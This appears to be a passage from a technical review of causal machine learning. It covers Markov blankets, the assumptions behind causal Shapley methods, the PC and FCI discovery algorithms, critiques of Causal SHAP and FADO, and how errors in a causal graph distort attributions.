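### When conditions stay the same

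A causal graph might also help prediction when the data distribution does not shift, by showing which features a model can ignore. The features to keep are then the Markov blanket, which includes effects of the outcome. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* on 3,450 simulated tasks, each with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 cases. They compared models trained on all features with models trained on the true blanket, which they call the Markov boundary.

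| Model | Median reduction in error from using the true blanket |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 35% |
| Neural network | 24% |
| TabICL (pretrained on synthetic tables) | 18% |
| TabPFN (pretrained on synthetic tables) | 12% |
| XGBoost | 4% |
| Lasso | 2% |

With unlimited data, the other features would do no harm. With limited data, each one adds a coefficient to estimate. For ordinary linear regression with Gaussian features, $n$ cases, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $p$ features that include the blanket, the expected squared error is

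$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n - p - 1}$$

With 1,000 cases, this is about $1.02\sigma^2$ for 20 features and $2\sigma^2$ for 500. The Lasso and XGBoost gain little because they already leave out many features.

The blanket was much less useful when an algorithm had to find it. Of the three algorithms tested, one could not finish with 100 features and the other two stopped at 200, but the blanket helped most with more than 200 features. At 200 features, ridge regression predicted better with the features selected by Grow-Shrink, the most reliable algorithm, than with the full set in 99% of tasks, but TabPFN did so in only 37%. The algorithms often left out features in the blanket, which usually harms prediction more than including a useless feature.

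Leaving out features that were parents of the outcome's children but had no direct link to the outcome also made predictions clearly worse for ridge regression and TabPFN. Such features can act as suppressors, so their predictive value is not evidence that they are causally relevant.

### Transfer as evidence about causes

How well a feature transfers doesn't establish whether it is a cause. The symptom score transfers well when hospitals differ only in exposure, though it is not a cause, and exposure is a real cause that transfers badly when poverty is hidden. Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that restricting a model to known causes is a poor default for survey and hospital data like theirs, but they therefore give no reason to doubt that education affects diabetes. A health department deciding whether to spend money on education would need an estimate of what happens to diabetes when education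 changes, which these accuracy comparisons don't provide.

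## Where the causal graph comes from and what happens when it is wrong

A health department that wants to know how more education would affect diabetes needs a causal graph, data from several environments or some other causal assumption. The table lists the assumptions behind the methods in the previous sections and the PC algorithm, which learns a graph from data. A dash means the method does not rely on the assumption.

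| Method | Causal knowledge | Causal sufficiency | Faithfulness | Positivity | No environment acts on $Y$ | Model class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal and conditional Shapley | None | – | – | – | – | Any |
| Asymmetric Shapley | Partial order of features | – | – | – | – | Any |
| Causal Shapley | Partial order, and the source of dependence within groups | Between groups | – | Yes | – | Any |
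| Shapley Flow | Full graph of features | Yes | – | Yes | – | A fitted equation per feature |
| Causal integrated gradients | Full graph of features | Yes | – | – | – | Additive noise |
| do-Shapley | Full graph with $Y$ | Not if the graph shows the hidden causes and the effects are identifiable | – | Yes | – | Any |
| cc-Shapley | Full graph with $Y$ | Yes | – | Yes | – | Any |
| Intrinsic contribution | Full graph with $Y$ | Yes | – | – | – | A known form, such as additive noise |
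| Invariant causal prediction | Environments only | For $Y$ and its parents | – | – | Yes | Linear, or a valid nonlinear test |
| Ancestry search | Environments only | – | Yes | – | Yes | As above |
| PC algorithm | None | Yes | Yes | – | – | A valid independence test |
| Can data refute it? | In part | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Often |

If a causal graph without hidden variables has no arrow between two features, it implies that they are independent once certain other features are known, and a test on observational data may show that they are not. A graph that connects every pair of variables implies no independence, so observational data cannot contradict it.

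Causal sufficiency is harder to check. For a single treatment and outcome, it usually means that no unrecorded variable influences both. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) calls this assumption untestable in practice. With more variables, some patterns of independence can reveal a hidden common cause, but only if faithfulness holds.

Some violations of faithfulness can be detected in the data. In the example with two exclusive-or coins, every pair of variables is independent but the three together are not, and no causal graph produces this pattern without a coincidence. Effects that cancel exactly, as in the drug and blood pressure example, produce no such pattern.

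Positivity is easier to check, because an analyst can look for combinations of feature values that never occur, though in a small sample the analyst can't tell an impossible combination from a rare one. Residuals can also give evidence against a linear model. If no set of features is invariant, an environment may have acted on the outcome. But a wrong set can also pass the invariance test, as one did when the symptom score defined the environments.

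### Graphs from experts

An analyst can draw the graph from expert knowledge, learn it from data, or combine the two. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, accepts that nobody can confirm in practice that a graph is exactly right. He still argues for using one because it makes explicit the assumptions that analysts would otherwise leave unstated. This is a good reason to draw a graph, but the numbers computed from it can still be wrong.

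Leaving out an arrow is usually a more dangerous mistake than adding an unnecessary one. An arrow allows for a direct effect of any size, including zero, whereas leaving it out fixes the effect at zero. In the running example, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, an expert who forgot that exposure affects the symptom score would get causal Shapley values of 0.5 and 1, the same as the marginal ones, instead of 0.75 and 0.75. Leaving out a common cause also distorts the estimated effects on the outcome. In the version where poverty raises both exposure and disease severity, an analyst whose graph omits poverty would report the regression slope of 1.5 as the effect of exposure, when the true effect is 1.

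*Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) gives an example in which adding false arrows to the causal graph makes the conclusions less precise. A hidden variable influences both the treatment and the outcome, so the data determine only a range for the treatment's effect. Two instruments, which affect the outcome only through the treatment, narrow this range to between 0.01 and 0.41. If the analyst wrongly adds an arrow from one instrument to the outcome, the range widens to between −0.23 and 0.59, and with false arrows from both, it widens to between −0.35 and 0.67. These wider ranges still contain the correct one, but they no longer show that the treatment raises the outcome. Leaving out a real arrow from an instrument to the outcome can instead give a narrow range that excludes the true effect.

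Features defined from one another cause a different problem. Body mass index is weight divided by height squared, so an arrow from weight to body mass index represents arithmetic rather than a process in the body. Setting body mass index to 25 is also ambiguous, because someone could get there by losing fat or by losing muscle, with different effects on their health. This violates a standard assumption of causal inference, listed by Stith and colleagues, that a treatment has no hidden versions with different effects. Positivity fails too, since no two people have the same weight and height but different body mass indexes. The simplest remedy is to keep only the index or only the measurements behind it.

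Experts often know only part of the graph. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) gives the example of large graphs where someone knows how groups of variables influence one another but not how the variables within each group are related. Causal Shapley values can work with this partial knowledge, but do-Shapley values need the arrows between individual variables.

### Arrows that data cannot orient

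Causal discovery algorithms try to learn the missing arrows from data, and many rely on independence tests. These tests cannot distinguish $X \to Z$ from $Z \to X$, because the two variables are dependent in both graphs and there is no third variable to condition on. Graphs that imply the same independences are called *Markov equivalent*.

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is the classic method. It works in two phases:

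1. Connect every pair of variables. Remove the connection between two variables if they are independent, either on their own or given some set of other variables, starting with small sets. Record the set that made them independent.
2. Look for two unconnected variables with a common neighbour. If the neighbour was not in the recorded set, it must be a collider, so draw both arrows into it. Then orient any remaining connection for which one direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

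In the breakfast and diabetes example, carbohydrates and diabetes are independent without conditioning on glucose, so glucose is a collider and the algorithm finds both arrows. In the running example, exposure and the symptom score are independent only after conditioning on the disease. The algorithm therefore removes the connection between them and rules out the disease as a collider. Three graphs remain, and with Gaussian noise they can all produce the same data. The table gives the attributions for $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$ under each graph, with exposure first and the symptom score second.

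| Graph | do-Shapley (outcome) | Causal Shapley (prediction) |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ | 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| $X_2 \to Y \to X_1$ | 0, 4/3 | 1/3, 7/6 |
| $X_1 \leftarrow Y \to X_2$ | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

The predictor is the same in every row. Reversing the arrows moves all the credit for the outcome from exposure to the symptom score. If the disease causes both features, neither gets any credit.

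Features defined from one another can also mislead the algorithm. Once height and body mass index are known, weight is fixed, so it looks independent of every disease, and the algorithm may delete a real connection between weight and a disease.

### A worked case: Causal SHAP

Most of the attribution methods above require the user to supply the graph. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns it with the PC algorithm, then estimates the strength of the effects with a second algorithm, IDA. IDA estimates each effect by regression under each of the graphs that PC could not distinguish, which gives a list of possible values for that effect. In the running example, the list is 1, 0 and 0 for exposure and 0, 2/3 and 0 for the symptom score. If the assumptions hold, the smallest and largest values in a list bound the true effect.

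Causal SHAP does not keep these bounds. It averages the possible effects for each arrow, multiplies the averages along each path to the outcome and adds up the paths to get a total effect $W_i$ for each feature. It then computes causal Shapley values $\phi_i$, assuming linear relations with Gaussian noise among the features. It multiplies each value by the feature's share of the total effects and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction:

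$$\phi_i^{\text{new}} \;\propto\; \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}\;\phi_i$$

In the running example, the averaged effects of exposure and the symptom score are in a ratio of 3 to 2, although the true effects are 1 and 0. The ratio alone does not show that either effect might be zero.

Even with the correct graph, the result is hard to interpret because the method multiplies an attribution of the prediction by an effect on the outcome. The symptom score has no effect on the disease, so it gets zero and exposure gets the full 1.5. This is wrong about the model, which uses the symptom score, and about the disease, since setting exposure to 1 raises expected severity by 1, not 1.5. The rescaling can also reverse signs. If two features have Shapley values of 2 and −1 and effect shares of 0.2 and 0.8, their weighted values are 0.4 and −0.8, which add up to −0.4. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives −1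 and 2.

Ng and colleagues ran two tests on synthetic data with 1,000 cases each. In one, smoking and stress each raised both lung cancer risk and coffee consumption, but coffee had no effect on the risk. PC recovered the graph, and Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of zero, while Kernel SHAP, a standard approximation, gave it 1.95. Once smoking and stress are known, coffee adds no information about the risk, so an ideal model would ignore it. Kernel SHAP's large score therefore probably means that the fitted model did use coffee, which someone checking the model would want to know.

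The team used the SHAP values of a model without coffee as the correct scores for smoking and stress, and Causal SHAP came closest to them. The paper reports Causal SHAP's root mean squared error as 0.0167, but this is the sum of the squared errors, and the correct figure is about 0.09. Causal SHAP still ranks first after the correction.

In the other synthetic test, diet and sleep affected body mass index, which affected both cardiovascular risk and mental health. Causal SHAP again gave an attribution of zero to the feature that was not a cause. The main difficulty of causal discovery does not arise in either graph, because each contains colliders that let PC orient every arrow.

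The two medical data sets covered irritable bowel syndrome (368 people) and colorectal cancer (22,901 people). Their true graphs are unknown, so the team used an insertion test, which adds features in order of importance and measures how well the model predicts. On the bowel data, Causal SHAP reached an average AUC of 0.8594, against 0.8589 for conditional Shapley values, and on the cancer data 0.6271 against 0.6263 for Kernel SHAP. The standard deviations over five runs were about 0.02, so these leads are too small to be good evidence that Causal SHAP is better. Features that predict well also score well on this test, even if they are effects of the disease, so a high score would not show that the method finds causes.

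The method assumes there are no hidden variables. Ng and colleagues plan to relax this assumption and to combine several possible graphs instead of relying on one.

### How much damage wrong arrows do

To test how errors in the graph affect causal integrated gradients, Michiels and colleagues removed, added or reversed arrows amounting to 25%, 50% and 75% of the graph. Removing and reversing arrows did substantial damage, while false extra arrows made almost no difference. The result for extra arrows fits with the method's use of regression to estimate effects. Once a feature's real parents are in the regression, an earlier feature adds no information, so its estimated weight is close to zero.

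The location of the errors also mattered. In the simulation of developing cells, the score for recovering the driving transcription factors was 97.8 with the correct graph. It fell to 78.6, 61.8 and 50.7 as the team reversed more arrows in the core regulatory network. Errors among the housekeeping genes, which do not drive development, had no such effect. None of these changes introduced a hidden common cause, so the tests leave out one of the most likely errors.

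Smaller errors did less harm in *CAFÉ* (2025), a test of whether a model still depends on information that its developers tried to make it forget. The test follows influence from a feature to the model along a causal graph. When 5% to 20% of the arrows were corrupted at random, the test still ranked influences with an accuracy of 0.89 or above, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 with correct graphs. At 20%, the error in their estimated sizes roughly doubled. Deleting a feature's most important arrow did not hide its influence, because other routes to the model remained. A ranking may therefore stay accurate despite errors that make the individual estimates unreliable, at least when influence travels by several routes. When an indirect effect travels along a single chain, one missing arrow hides it completely.

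Using a method that needs no graph does not solve the problem if the question is causal. In a simulation by Parafita and colleagues, conditional Shapley values were closer than marginal ones to the true do-Shapley values, partly because half of the feature sets in that graph had the same value under the conditional and do-Shapley definitions. The conditional values still differed significantly from the true ones, partly because conditional averaging cannot block back-door paths.

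A better response is to compute the answer under every plausible graph. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) does this when advising individuals, looking for an action that would change a person's outcome under all the candidate graphs. A less strict version gives the graphs different weights. The paper also cites work on fairness that fits a linear model to each graph in a Markov equivalence class. In the running example, this approach would give a do-Shapley value between 0 and 1 for exposure and between 0 and 4/3 for the symptom score. These ranges are wide, but they correctly show that the data do not determine which feature matters.

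### Learning effects from simulated processes

A recent alternative is to train a neural network to estimate causal effects directly from a table of data. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, generate artificial data sets from random structural causal models. Because they know each model's equations, they can compute the true effect of every feature and train the network to predict these effects from the observational data alone. The trained network can then estimate the effect of every feature in a real table, without a graph, in a fraction of a second on a graphics processor.

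The target is the change in the average outcome when an intervention moves a feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome:

$$\tau_i = \frac{E[Y \mid do(X_i = +1)] - E[Y \mid do(X_i = -1)]}{\sigma_Y}$$

Here each feature is scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the running example, $\tau$ is $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for exposure and 0 for the symptom score. The definition changes one feature at a time, so $\tau$ is zero for both exclusive-or coins. It is also zero for a feature that affects the outcome only through its square, because −1 and +1 then have the same effect.

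The training models come from 11 families, including linear, polynomial and neural-network equations, and the noise comes from seven distributions. About 16% of the models contain a hidden common cause. The network was trained on roughly 1.2 million simulated data sets, each with 512 rows and 3 to 15 features.

Flaxman and colleagues then tested it on 500 new simulated models of each type. The table shows the correlation between estimated and true effects for models with five features.

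| Simulated process | FADO | LiNGAM | PC | Simple correlation | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Linear, Gaussian noise | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Linear, hidden common cause | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

LiNGAM did best where its assumptions held, but its correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.76 when the process had a hidden common cause. Given the true causal model, do-Shapley reached 0.94 in the hidden-cause setting, compared with 0.80 for FADO. Causal Shapley values reached only 0.52 to 0.77 even with the true model, as expected of a method that explains predictions.

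These results show the network learned its simulator well, but they are weaker evidence of how it performs on real data, because the test models came from the same families as the training models. Flaxman and colleagues also prove that an ideally trained network outputs the average effect over all simulated processes that fit the data, weighted by their probability. If several processes fit equally well, more data will not narrow them down to one.

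In the running example, the true values of $\tau$ for exposure and the symptom score are 1.41 and 0 under the first of the three Gaussian graphs, 0 and 1.63 under the second, and 0 and 0 under the third. If the simulator made all three graphs equally likely, an ideal network would output the averages, 0.47 and 0.54. It would rank the symptom above the exposure, and neither value would be correct under any of the graphs.

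FADO had more trouble with real outcomes. In a marketing experiment, a company randomly chose which of 42,613 customers received an e-mail and recorded who visited its website. The team added a column made of the outcome plus noise, which has no effect on anything. FADO estimated an effect of 1.03 for this column and −0.01 for the e-mail, although the experiment had found that the e-mail's effect was 0.22. SHAP also ranked the false column first. In simulations with small hand-built graphs, FADO had correctly assigned almost zero effect to variables caused by the outcome. But when the team combined real features with simulated outcomes, FADO assigned a similar false column an effect that averaged between 0.35 and 1.12 in size, depending on the type of simulation.

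The same simulations with real features do not support the claim by Flaxman and colleagues that FADO gives zero to proxies, features that are merely correlated with a cause. FADO's average estimate for a proxy was between 0.18 and 0.53, while that of ordinary multiple regression stayed below 0.02.

On 124 randomised trials, FADO's estimates for the treatment correlated with the measured effects at 0.85. This is encouraging, but in a randomised trial the association between treatment and outcome is already causal, so the test does not show that the network can separate causes from effects.

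The method's uncertainty estimates are useful as warnings. On a physical light tunnel, it estimated the largest effect for a sensor that does not influence the outcome, but marked that estimate as one of the least certain. Its stated confidence levels, however, are not reliable. Intervals that should contain the true effect 95% of the time did so 82% of the time for linear models with identifiable effects, and only 39% of the time for models with Gaussian noise.

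Stith and colleagues review related networks, known as *causal foundation models*, which estimate the effect of one treatment that the user names. The main choice for developers is whether to allow hidden common causes of treatment and outcome in the training data. CausalPFN's training data contain none, so its estimates converge to the true effect if the real process has none either. Do-PFN also trains on processes whose effects the data cannot determine, so that it can report more uncertainty when a hidden cause is possible. A third model, CausalFM, has separate versions for different assumptions, including one for data with an instrument.

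The assumptions in the table at the start of this section therefore still apply, but the developers make them when they write the simulator, by deciding how often hidden causes occur, how strong effects are and which kinds of noise are possible. A doctor can object to a particular arrow in a hand-drawn graph much more easily than to a distribution over a million random graphs. Stith and colleagues note that nobody has yet published research on the quality of these simulators for causal models.

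### When the inputs are not causal variables

All of these methods assume that each feature can have causes and effects. A pixel is not a useful variable in this sense. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, therefore replace the pixels with a short list of features that people can recognise, such as the shape of a bird's wing. They then run a causal discovery algorithm on these features and the model's output $\hat Y$ to explain, at the model level, which visible features affect the output.

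Any such list is likely to be incomplete, so they use the FCI algorithm, which extends PC to allow for hidden common causes. They add one piece of knowledge, that the output cannot influence what is in the image. Each feature $Z$ can then have one of three connections to the output:

| Connection | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $Z \to \hat Y$ | The feature is a cause of the output |
| $Z \leftrightarrow \hat Y$ | A hidden variable causes both, and the feature is not a cause of the output |
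| $Z \mathbin{\circ\!\!\to} \hat Y$ | The feature is a cause, or there is a hidden common cause, or both |

If there is no connection between a feature and the output, they are independent given some of the other features. The method assumes faithfulness and requires that no feature on the list determine another.

Sani and colleagues used a simulation to show how FCI can detect a missing feature. They generated 5,000 images containing bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a positive label more likely. Circles and horizontal bars made rectangles more likely, but rectangles had no effect on the label. A neural network trained on the pixels was right for 81% of test images. When the team left circles off the list of features, FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output and correctly marked rectangles as connected to it only through a hidden common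 cause.

The reasoning is similar to that of PC. Among images with the same vertical bars, horizontal bars are unrelated to the output, but they become related to it once the rectangles are known. The rectangle is therefore a collider between the horizontal bars and the output, so an arrow must point into it from the output's side. Since the output cannot change the image, that arrow must come from something hidden.

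In a test on 3,538 photographs of birds, the team repeated the analysis on 50 resampled data sets. Wing shape and wing pattern appeared most consistently as possible causes of the network's classification. Methods such as LIME and SHAP highlighted regions of the image, which cannot show whether a wing's shape or its pattern mattered.

The other test on real data used 239 chest X-rays, 120 of them from patients with pneumonia, and seven findings taken from radiologists' reports. Fluid around the lung, collapsed lung tissue and infiltration were the most stable possible causes of the network's output. Sani and colleagues call this reassuring, but the choice of images weakens the result. They chose comparison images whose reports listed no findings, so all seven findings occurred only in pneumonia patients. A common finding would then be associated with any reasonably accurate output, whether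 or not the network responded to that finding.

FCI can identify only features that someone has labelled. For the pneumothorax network, it could not identify the chest drain as a cause unless the data recorded which films showed one. Where researchers can edit the images, a direct experiment is more convincing. Sani and colleagues describe a study of a commercial skin cancer classifier that compared the same images with and without violet highlighting. The highlighting significantly changed how likely the classifier was to classify a lesion as cancerous, and the researchers did not need a causal graph to show this.
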